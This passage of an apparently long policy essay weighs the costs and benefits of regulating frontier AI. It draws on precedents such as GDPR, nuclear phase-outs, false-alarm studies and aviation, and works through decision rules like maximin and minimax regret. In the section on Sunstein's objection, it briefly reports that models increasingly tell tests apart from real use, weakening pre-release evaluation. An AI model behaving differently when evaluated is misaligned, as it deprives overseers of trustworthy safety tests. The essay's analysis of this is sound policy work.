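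This paper replaces their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which used only Austria and France for comparison, relied mainly on counts of software releases, and included data from the Easter holiday, when many programmers are away. The later version adds Spain, ends its data before Good Friday and measures output more broadly. Anyone who cites the block as proof that AI restrictions damage productivity should address the later result, which doesn't show a general loss.

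Kreitmeir and Raschky still warn that sudden bans impose economic costs. Their results give this only limited support, since the clearest loss was in closing issues. The main difficulty is that Italians could easily get around the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and rival chatbots stayed available. The German closures were costly largely because coal replaced the reactors, whereas Italian programmers lost one tool among several. A lasting ban on all such tools could cost more, especially now that they write much better code than in 2023.

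### Phone apps after the EU's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Among other things, it required app developers to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and erase their data. The law set conditions on products without banning them, so it is a closer precedent for the EU AI Act than a reactor shutdown is.

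*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to GDPR and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's economic model of the app market, long-run consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, is about a third lower with the law than without it.

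The fall in new apps is the more worrying result. Many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users, but nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving their number also removes some future successes. People who fear overregulation are worried about this kind of loss.

With millions of apps, sampling error is a minor concern, but it is harder to tell whether the law caused the change. In a response to the paper, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that it had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out. They think other factors may explain the disappearances better. For instance, the data would look much the same if Google had removed poor apps from its store in the same months. A good control group would need similar apps that the law did not affect, and those are hard to find when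 one store serves the whole world.

The estimate of lost consumer surplus also depends on the model, because nobody can observe the apps that developers never made. A loss is plausible, since complying with the law costs money and many small apps earn very little, but its size is much less certain.

Janßen and colleagues do not put a value on the privacy people gained. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the American research organisation that issued the paper, notes that the law made apps less intrusive. Suppose each user lost $30 a year because there were fewer apps. The law would still have left them better off if the extra privacy was worth more than $30 a year to them, and the count of missing apps cannot show whether it was.

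### Why the safety benefit is hard to measure

People notice privacy, so researchers could ask what they would pay for it. The benefit of preventing a disaster is harder to observe. Power plants burn coal every hour and people die in cold weather every winter, so a few years of data are enough to estimate those harms. But a reactor accident on the scale of Fukushima might happen in Germany once in two thousand years, so seven years of data would almost certainly show no accident, whether or not the reactors were running.

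Consider an invented restriction that costs exactly $10 billion a year and reduces the chance of an accident that would cost $2 trillion:

| Yearly chance without the rule | Yearly chance with the rule | Expected benefit a year | Net result a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | $2 billion | loss of $8 billion |
| 0.6% | 0.1% | $10 billion | breaks even |
| 1.2% | 0.1% | $22 billion | gain of $12 billion |

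The cost is the same in every row, so measuring it more precisely would not help to choose between them. Waiting a few years would not help either, because even without the rule, the chance of seven years with no accident is about 99 percent in the top row and 92 percent in the bottom row. Critics could point to seven years without an accident as proof that the rule was unnecessary, even if it was well worth having.

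Engineers and statisticians can use thousands of reactor-years of experience to narrow the range of plausible accident risks for nuclear power, which is why the case against the German phase-out is fairly strong. If a government restricts frontier AI models, economists could probably estimate the lost output within a few years, but the size of the avoided risk could remain in dispute for decades because AI has no comparable record.

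## Comparisons with other technologies and past warnings

Several researchers have reviewed the long record of warnings about older technologies to count how often governments regulated a danger that turned out not to exist.

### How often the alarm was false

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of past hazards, all involving missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but said they received none they could use. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes a chapter on false alarms to fill this gap.

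In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few writers, including Aaron Wildavsky, whom Kuran and Sunstein relied on in discussing Love Canal.

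A case had to pass two tests to count as a confirmed false alarm. Regulators must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list a verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
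| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four false alarms out of 88 cases is less than 5 percent, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms "is misplaced". But 5 percent is not an error rate, because the 88 include alarms that no government acted on and questions that scientists had not settled. Of the 32 cases with a clear answer, 28 were real risks and four, or one in eight, were false alarms. If governments regulated all of the unsettled cases too, the share of false alarms could eventually be anywhere from 6 percent (4 in 64) to 56 percent (36 in 64).

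Critics of regulation supplied most of the list and presumably chose cases they thought were strong, so it was still a hard test for supporters of precaution. Yet it includes the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, both of which Hansen and Tickner classify as real risks.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argues that Hansen and Tickner's criteria for a "real" risk were too loose. He objects that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and took statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proof of cause. The choice of criteria matters for cases such as Love Canal, which Hansen and Tickner class as a real risk. Given the reassuring follow-up studies of residents, another reviewer could reasonably call it unsettled. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases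 differently, but they stand by their main result.

The 2013 report also came from people with a strong point of view. The agency's director opened it by saying there is "something profoundly wrong" with the way we live. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who started the project, blames "vested interests" for opposition to precaution. Hansen sat on the report's editorial team. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precaution, called the report "highly political" in a response on the Cambridge Network website. That description is fair, but it doesn't make any particular verdict in the report wrong. The Alliance also misread one of those verdicts, claiming that the report treats the danger of the MMR vaccine as an open question. Hansen and Tickner write that large studies found no link with autism, and they count the scare as an alarm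 that never led to regulation.

As with the phone apps that GDPR may have deterred, no list of this kind can include products that nobody developed because of precaution. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms can encourage innovation, citing the new sweeteners that competed with saccharin. But the benefit was mixed, because the new sweeteners cost more than saccharin, which scientists now think does not cause cancer in people.

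Hansen and Tickner's verdict on nuclear power is also unconvincing. They say critics of the American halt in reactor building overlooked radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. Waste is a risk, but cost isn't a harm that safety rules prevent, and the rules caused part of it. They add that the halt was never a formal ban, so nuclear power would fail their first test anyway. Under that test, if a country regulated an industry until nobody wanted to build, the halt would still not count as regulation.

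### Swine flu and asbestos

Of the four confirmed false alarms, only food irradiation resembles the overregulation that AI companies fear. Two of the others were government programmes, one to vaccinate against swine flu and one to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the third, saccharin, only had to carry a warning label. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food, but the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found the technique safe for consumers, so the long delay fits poorly with Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that regulators can catch such mistakes quickly. However, shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food even after it became legal, so regulation explains only part of the loss.

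The swine flu case is more relevant to forecasts than to restrictions. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and three popular theories about flu cycles suggested that it could return as an epidemic the next winter. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population, and Congress agreed with little debate.

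About 40 million people had received the swine flu vaccine by December 1976, when US officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease possibly linked to the vaccine. The feared epidemic did not occur. Direct spending on the programme and the lawsuits that followed came to roughly $225 million.

The programme was a false alarm, but it was probably not an overreaction, because that depends on what officials knew at the time. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only money, the planned programme would have been worthwhile if it had at least a

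135 / 3,900 ≈ 3.5 percent

chance of preventing another one. The actual bill raises the threshold to just under 6 percent. Given what scientists believed about flu, a chance of that size was plausible.

Officials did overlook a better option. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some members considered this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long, but the committee never properly discussed it. Storing the vaccine would have kept it available and avoided the injuries, at the risk of reaching some people too late.

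The episode gives some support to the panic version of the AI argument, because a government spent a great deal within months on the basis of a forecast. But officials remembered the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. They were also buying a product from drug companies, which is much easier politically than stopping an industry from selling one.

Asbestos is one of the best-known missed warnings. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last commonly used type until 1999. Even the Scientific Alliance accepts that failing to recognize the danger led to avoidable deaths. It objects that the eventual ban makes householders dispose of old ceiling boards containing tiny amounts of asbestos as if they were truly hazardous. Earlier limits would have kept much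 of that material out of buildings, leaving less for a strict rule to cover later. The accident version of the AI argument predicts this pattern, though a single case can't show how common it is.

Hansen and Tickner claim that false alarms are much rarer than missed warnings, but the evidence doesn't support a comparison. They searched systematically for alleged false alarms, while the agency's editors picked their missed warnings by hand. A fair comparison would take all the warnings scientists gave in some period and check what governments did about each one and who turned out to be right.

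### Uneven precaution and rules after disasters

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and others, compared how Europe and the United States regulated 100 risks. Neither was consistently stricter, although people often assume that Europe is cautious about new technology and the United States is not. Each took precautions against some risks and was relaxed about others. The comparison suggests that a country's general reputation for caution is a poor guide to how it will treat AI, though it can't show which side was right about any given risk.

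Wiener also co-edited *Policy Shock* (2017), a book about how governments changed their rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its ten case studies found responses ranging from cosmetic gestures to much tighter standards. The final chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), notes that some disasters change little and suggests Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as examples. Some major rules also come without a disaster, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990. The editors chose cases in which some change had followed, so the book can explain how disasters lead to rules but not how often they do.

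In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) argues that a crisis is more likely to bring a serious response when officials already have reforms they had been unable to pass, the harm is severe, there are clear villains and victims, people feel it could happen to them, and similar events keep happening. Love Canal met most of these conditions, including the first, since the EPA had begun drafting a law before the story broke. A major AI accident probably would too, because the public could name the company responsible and might use its products every day.

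Balleisen also finds that the process often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to establish what went wrong and then to write and apply new rules. AI changes so quickly that rules arriving this late, even if careful and well informed, might cover systems that nobody uses any more.

### Reactors and weapons

Much of the writing comparing AI with nuclear technology is about bombs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over all others and is misleading American policymakers. She notes that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire advanced AI.

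Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the power of individuals. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. A missile kills within half an hour, but the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. She wants the government to have more time to deal with those threats.

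Comparing AI to a bomb raises nearly the opposite worry from a Chernobyl moment. People who make this comparison tend to fear losing a race, which is a reason to build faster, while those who compare AI to a reactor may fear an accident or the rules that would follow one. The popularity of the weapons comparison is therefore no evidence that AI will share the fate of nuclear power.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four groups, covering the early years of atomic technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group is mainly about industries such as nuclear power, and most of the work in it is recent.

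Critics of the analogy say that AI is too different from nuclear technology. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful as a source of concepts such as deterrence, as a warning against policies that failed, or as a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of the research she reviewed, but not of the Chernobyl argument. That argument predicts that similar causes will have similar effects, so it only works if the two technologies are alike in the relevant ways. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably over-represents people who find the analogy useful.

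The works on domestic regulation are mostly optimistic. Hatz reports lessons about safety culture, independent oversight, liability and incident reporting, but no warning that reactor rules stifled the industry. Some of these writers see too little caution in nuclear history. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which explicitly compares AI with reactors rather than weapons, cites research finding that Japan's system of nuclear oversight before Fukushima encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while still following formal procedures.

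### How AI differs from nuclear power

A rule that changes during a reactor's long and expensive construction can ruin the project. Developers train AI models in months and can modify them after release, which makes new rules cheaper to follow and overreaction less likely. But rapid development can make a sensible rule excessive. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU AI Act presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will cover an increasing number of ordinary models unless someone updates it.

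Governments could give up reactors because coal and gas plants kept supplying electricity. An older or rival model can often replace a restricted one, as other chatbots did in Italy, so narrow restrictions on AI would probably be easy to impose and fairly cheap. Nothing could replace AI altogether, and businesses that rely on it would resist a general ban. Sweeping restrictions are therefore less likely than they were for nuclear power, but they would cost more.

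Only a few companies develop frontier models, so regulators know whom to inspect. Strict rules are therefore easier to enforce on these companies, and regulators are somewhat more likely to overreact against them, though probably not against the many businesses that build products on their models. The frontier companies also share a reputation, as nuclear operators did when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and there are few enough of them to set up a similar system.

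Overreaction is more likely with AI because models are easy to copy. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied by anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Some researchers want governments to control advanced chips much as they control uranium, but Hatz notes that released weights could undermine such controls. As in the earlier example, a rule that halves a 1 percent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident is worth $5 billion a year. If copies are already circulating where the rule can't be enforced, and it removes only 5 percent of the risk, the benefit falls to $500 million a year, and the rule is no longer worth having if it costs $1 billion a year. This is a reason to test models before release, when a rule can still have its full effect.

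The worst outcomes that people forecast for AI are far worse than any reactor accident. If those forecasts have even a small chance of being right, they can justify expensive rules and make a strict rule less likely to be an overreaction. But fear of extinction could also be used to justify almost any restriction, even if the forecasts are wrong. So far, politics has probably worked against strict rules. Hatz reports that governments lack the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that the bombing of Hiroshima produced about nuclear weapons.

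International rivalry also makes heavy rules less likely. A country that stopped building power reactors had little reason to fear other countries building more. With AI, American opponents of regulation can argue that any delay helps China. Some models of technology races in Hatz's review suggest that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, which points towards too little caution. Rivalry could still lead to other heavy restrictions, such as secrecy and export controls. Two researchers who studied the early atomic age warn that secrecy can harm decision-making and destroy the trust that cooperation requires.

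The AI industry is also in a stronger political position than nuclear power was in the 1980s, when American utilities had stopped ordering reactors and coal and oil interests had reason to oppose nuclear power. AI companies are growing, and no similarly wealthy rival industry would clearly gain from stopping them. But this political strength may not last. Kierans and colleagues point out that concern about a disaster led Congress to help the nuclear industry in 1957 by limiting what operators would have to pay after an accident. That support did not prevent the rules and cancellations of the 1970s.

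Rivalry and political strength probably matter most because they directly affect whether a government is willing to regulate. They apply mainly to the United States and China. A country without a leading AI company has less to lose from strict rules and may find them more attractive.

### Aviation

Air travel grew enormously in the same decades that reactor building collapsed, despite many fatal crashes and strict rules. Regulators had to approve each type of airliner before it could carry passengers. Accidents and heavy regulation are therefore not enough to stop a technology that people want.

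Kierans and colleagues describe how developers of aircraft software must document their work so that regulators can trace and audit it. They claim that these requirements helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but they give no figures. Aviation rules have also restricted the industry, as when the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. That ban and fuel costs are both reasons why today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s.

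Accident investigation may be the more useful lesson. Balleisen suggests the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model for a permanent, independent agency that investigates crises. The board finds causes and recommends changes, but other agencies write the rules, so it has less reason to defend them. A permanent agency can also start work immediately, before politicians commit to an explanation.

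The Boeing 737 MAX shows how narrow the response to a disaster can be. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. American regulators let it fly again after about twenty months, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software. The grounding hurt Boeing badly, but other airliners kept flying because investigators had traced the problem to one model.

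An AI accident might allow an equally narrow response if investigators could identify the faulty system and explain the failure. Both would be harder than in aviation, because copies of the model might be running in many places and even its developers may not understand why it behaved as it did. Aviation also became safer because people learned from a long series of crashes, each of which killed hundreds of people at most. Investigators could learn from small AI incidents too, but those might reveal little about a new kind of catastrophe.

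## Decision theory: precaution under deep uncertainty

Governments may have to decide how strictly to regulate AI before anyone knows how likely a catastrophe is. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, includes several rules for choosing without reliable odds. The best known in politics is the precautionary principle, some versions of which are much stronger than others.

### Weak and strong forms of the principle

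The usual source for the weak form is the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under its Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because the principle covers only cost-effective measures, a government can follow it and still reject any rule whose cost exceeds its expected benefit. The government gives up only the argument that someone must prove a harm before anyone acts, so it is hard to see what Andreessen could object to.

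The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives as its main example a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Applied to AI, the strong form would require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which is roughly what Stuart Russell wants.

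There are also positions in between. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets out four versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The AI rules in the last column are illustrations:

| Version | What it requires | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out regulation | Companies must report incidents |
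| Margin of safety | Activity stays below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A cap on certain dangerous capabilities |
| Best available technology | Operators use the best safeguards unless they can show there is no appreciable risk | Top-grade security for model weights |
| Prohibitory | A ban applies unless supporters can show there is no appreciable risk | No release without proof of safety |

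### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one because he thinks nobody can follow it consistently. If governments must prevent every possible serious harm, they must also prevent the harms that their own rules might cause. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal and gas. Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but also keep good ones from people who need them. After Chernobyl the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people, and Sunstein doubts that this clearly improved their health, given the anxiety and depression that relocation can cause. In each case the strong principle forbids both acting and doing nothing. He thinks people miss this because they feel losses more sharply than gains, so they notice new dangers and overlook benefits they never receive.

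The same applies to AI, where a strict rule might delay a new medicine or a tool that finds flaws in software. This objection is convincing against a principle that covers every risk at once, but it has less force against a burden of proof for one class of products. Drug regulators already make manufacturers show that their medicines are safe, and they still approve new ones. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends the strong form along these lines. He says that it doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs, and that its main merit is to make firms study a product's hazards before it hurts anyone.

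Sunstein concedes that everything depends on what the firm has to show. In the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe, demanding proof amounts to a ban until the science improves. Demanding reasonable evidence would be much milder. Shifting the burden of proof therefore decides who pays for the research, but not how strict the rule is.

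### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the precautionary principle by limiting where it applies. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes his opening example. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B seems the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is called maximin.

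Gardiner does not recommend maximin in general. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he thinks it is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

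These conditions avoid the paralysis that Sunstein describes, because the principle applies only where being cautious means giving up little. How well they fit AI depends on the harm and the rule in question.

Reliable probabilities are missing for human extinction but less scarce for fraud and cyberattacks, where investigators can count incidents. Sunstein also thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can usually give at least a range. That seems true of AI as well. Someone may have no idea whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent and still be confident that it is below 90 percent.

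The condition about gains causes the most difficulty. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and presumably most of them find the systems useful. A ban on AI would clearly fail the condition, but a rule that delayed a few frontier models by some months for testing might meet it, since people would keep the systems they already have.

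The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes, possibly including extinction, are too bad for any gain to outweigh. But on that reading, people who fear extinction would have to accept any sacrifice to avoid it, and the condition would no longer limit anything.

Extinction is unacceptable by almost anyone's standards, so the third condition looks easy to meet. However, maximin also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable outcome. Strict rules in one country cannot do that if companies elsewhere build the same systems. The worst outcome would then be equally bad with or without the rules, so maximin would give no reason to prefer them. This supports international agreements, or rules aimed at dangers a single country can control.

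Some AI dangers qualify as credible threats more easily than others. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence for extinction through loss of control is less direct. Sunstein points out in a footnote that requiring a credible threat also creates a logical problem. Dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging it very unlikely, but the first condition supposes that nobody has reliable probabilities. Gardiner's principle therefore needs at least a rough judgment of probability.

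Earlier applications are a reason for care. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops might meet his conditions, and in 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster defended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein calls both examples badly out of date. Elster's argument required the best outcomes of the alternatives to be as good as those of nuclear power, and the German phase-out, which cost roughly $12 billion a year, suggests that they were considerably worse. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule can capture precaution and looks instead to the varied practices that keep navigation safe. The AI case supports that criticism, since the answer changes with the rule under discussion.

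### Three decision rules and one table

An invented example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that AI would bring a country benefits worth $1,000 billion over ten years if it had no rules. The harm from AI will turn out to be either severe, costing $2,000 billion, or too mild to count. Light rules cost $20 billion and prevent 70 percent of the severe harm. Strict rules cost $300 billion, mostly in lost benefits, and prevent 95 percent of it. The net results, in billions of dollars, are:

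| Policy | Harm is severe | Harm is mild |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Light rules | 380 | 980 |
| Strict rules | 600 | 700 |

Expected value multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up. If p is the probability that the harm is severe, then:

No rules: 1,000 − 2,000p

Light rules: 980 − 600p

Strict rules: 700 − 100p

Having no rules comes out best if p is below 1.4 percent (20 / 1,400). Light rules come out best if p is between 1.4 and 56 percent (280 / 500), and strict rules come out best if it is higher.

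Maximin does not use p. It compares only the worst results, which are −1,000, 380 and 600, and so selects strict rules. In this table, that is the same as assuming severe harm is certain. Elster accepted this implication, writing that under uncertainty it is rational to act as if the worst "is bound to happen", again provided the best outcomes are equal.

Minimax regret also does without p, but it counts lost benefits. For each column, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy in that column:

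| Policy | Regret if severe | Regret if mild | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Light rules | 220 | 20 | 220 |
| Strict rules | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Light rules have the smallest maximum regret, 220, so minimax regret favours them. If the true probability is 1 percent, the three methods give different answers, because expected value favours no rules and maximin favours strict ones.

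If the two columns are treated as equally likely, the choice between light and strict rules depends on how the outcomes are divided. At 50 percent each, light rules beat strict rules by 680 to 650. But if severe harm is split into cyberattacks and pandemics, with the same results for each, there are three equally likely columns. Severe harm then gets two-thirds of the probability, and strict rules win by about 633 to 580, even though the actual risks haven't changed. Sunstein rightly calls this method essentially arbitrary.

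Maximin's recommendation also depends on which scenarios are in the table, so whoever lists them can decide the outcome. For example, the table could include a natural pandemic that costs $1,500 billion and that only rapid progress in AI can stop. If strict rules slow that progress too much and light rules do not, adding this column lowers the worst result under strict rules to −800. The worst result under light rules is still 380, so maximin now favours light rules.

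The result depends just as much on the figures for the rules. If light rules prevent only half of the severe harm, minimax regret switches to strict rules, and expected value does so once p exceeds 31 percent. If severe harm costs $100 trillion and the original effectiveness figures hold, minimax regret again selects strict rules, and expected value does so once p exceeds 1.1 percent. Supporters of light and strict rules probably disagree in large part about these quantities. Better evidence on how well light rules work might narrow the disagreement more than agreeing on a decision rule would.

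Maximin is the hardest of the three methods to defend for ordinary regulation. In one of Sunstein's examples, it would require banning a new technology that could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but accepts that it can make sense under some conditions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. Minimax regret handles lost benefits better, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson denies that it expresses precaution, which he thinks means avoiding the worst case.

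A compromise is to give bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for doing so. One is that people dislike not knowing the odds. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known, which the paper finds a better foundation for the precautionary principle. Good estimates of AI risk would remove the first reason for caution, but the second would still justify some extra caution. Someone who puts p at 1 percent but gives the severe outcome twice its normal weight would act as if p were 2 percent, and would choose light rules over none. That seems a defensible amount of caution, and it still requires a view about p.

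### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use the available estimates of AI extinction risk to set policy. A forecaster can rely on past frequencies, as an insurer does, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for asteroids. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory. Forecasters therefore have only personal judgment, and putting a percentage on it makes speculation look like measurement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "pseudo-quantification". They accept that concrete evidence of an extinction risk might come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about other speculative risks, such as alien invasion.

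The published figures give them some support. Bates's contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, while the contest itself worked with a range of 7 to 35 percent. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Readers who see both figures have good reason to doubt each of them.

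Averages still matter for decisions. Suppose two theories about AI seem equally plausible, one implying a risk of 0.1 percent and the other 10 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric average, which is less sensitive to high figures, is 1 percent. In the original payoff table, light rules are the best choice at 5 percent, and no rules are best at 1 percent. Calculating expected value requires the ordinary average, because the country faces the full 10 percent risk if the pessimistic theory is right. A government can therefore believe that the risk is probably small and still have good reason to pay to reduce it.

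Some sceptics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence and concentrating on harms that people can already observe. It warns that many experts who share the same biases add little evidence. That warning is fair, and the problem it describes resembles the informational cascade at Love Canal. But a government that dismisses a forecast must still decide whether to regulate. In the table, a government that chooses no rules is acting as if p were below 1.4 percent, which it cannot know if nobody can estimate the risk.

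Narayanan and Kapoor recommend addressing the risk with policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Better cybersecurity is an obvious candidate, since it also protects against ordinary criminals. Such policies are easy to support, but requiring them to help even if the risk is negligible excludes any measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe, however cheap, just as if the risk were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictive policies would probably make extinction more likely, but their doubts about estimating the probability of unique events apply to that claim too.

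Governments often don't need a precise figure. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when officials can at least put bounds on the benefits. A rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall. Similarly, in the payoff table, someone who puts p at 3 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent should both choose light rules. Their disagreement would matter only if one of the thresholds lay between their estimates.

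### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

At the other extreme, expected-value reasoning can let a tiny probability of a large enough harm outweigh everything else. If a life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a rule that halved a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $40 billion. If the loss also includes 100 trillion possible future people, a rule that halved a one-in-a-billion chance would be worth $500 billion. No evidence could distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in ten billion, yet the value of the rule would change by a factor of ten. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or "Pascal's mugging" when someone exploits it by threatening an enormous harm.

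The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy. Strict AI rules might, with some tiny probability, prevent an invention that would have saved humanity from an asteroid or a plague. Nobody can show that one remote chance is larger than the other, so policy should not rest on either. Gardiner's credibility condition would exclude both. Another solution is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a government could ignore a substantial risk by dividing it into many parts that each fall below the cut-off.

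This problem would undermine the case for AI rules only if the case depended on minute probabilities, and most people who worry about AI don't think it does. Bates considered his own estimate radically low, and it was still 1.6 percent. Sunstein thinks a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and the AI estimates are far higher. They might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but a critic has to argue for that, and comparing a 1 percent risk to Pascal's mugging doesn't refute it. Probability neglect is a reason to be wary of overregulation, since a frightened public may not notice if the estimate falls from 1 percent to one in a million.

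### How much evidence should come before rules?

Bengio and colleagues call the practical problem an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake is worse.

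A natural response to deep uncertainty is to ask for better evidence first. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that policy should both draw on evidence and help produce it. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, quotes them as writing that AI policymaking should "place a premium on evidence", and adds that, in their account, what counts as credible evidence differs between areas of AI policy. Where experts disagree about a risk, Bommasani and colleagues want officials to look for ways to produce evidence faster.

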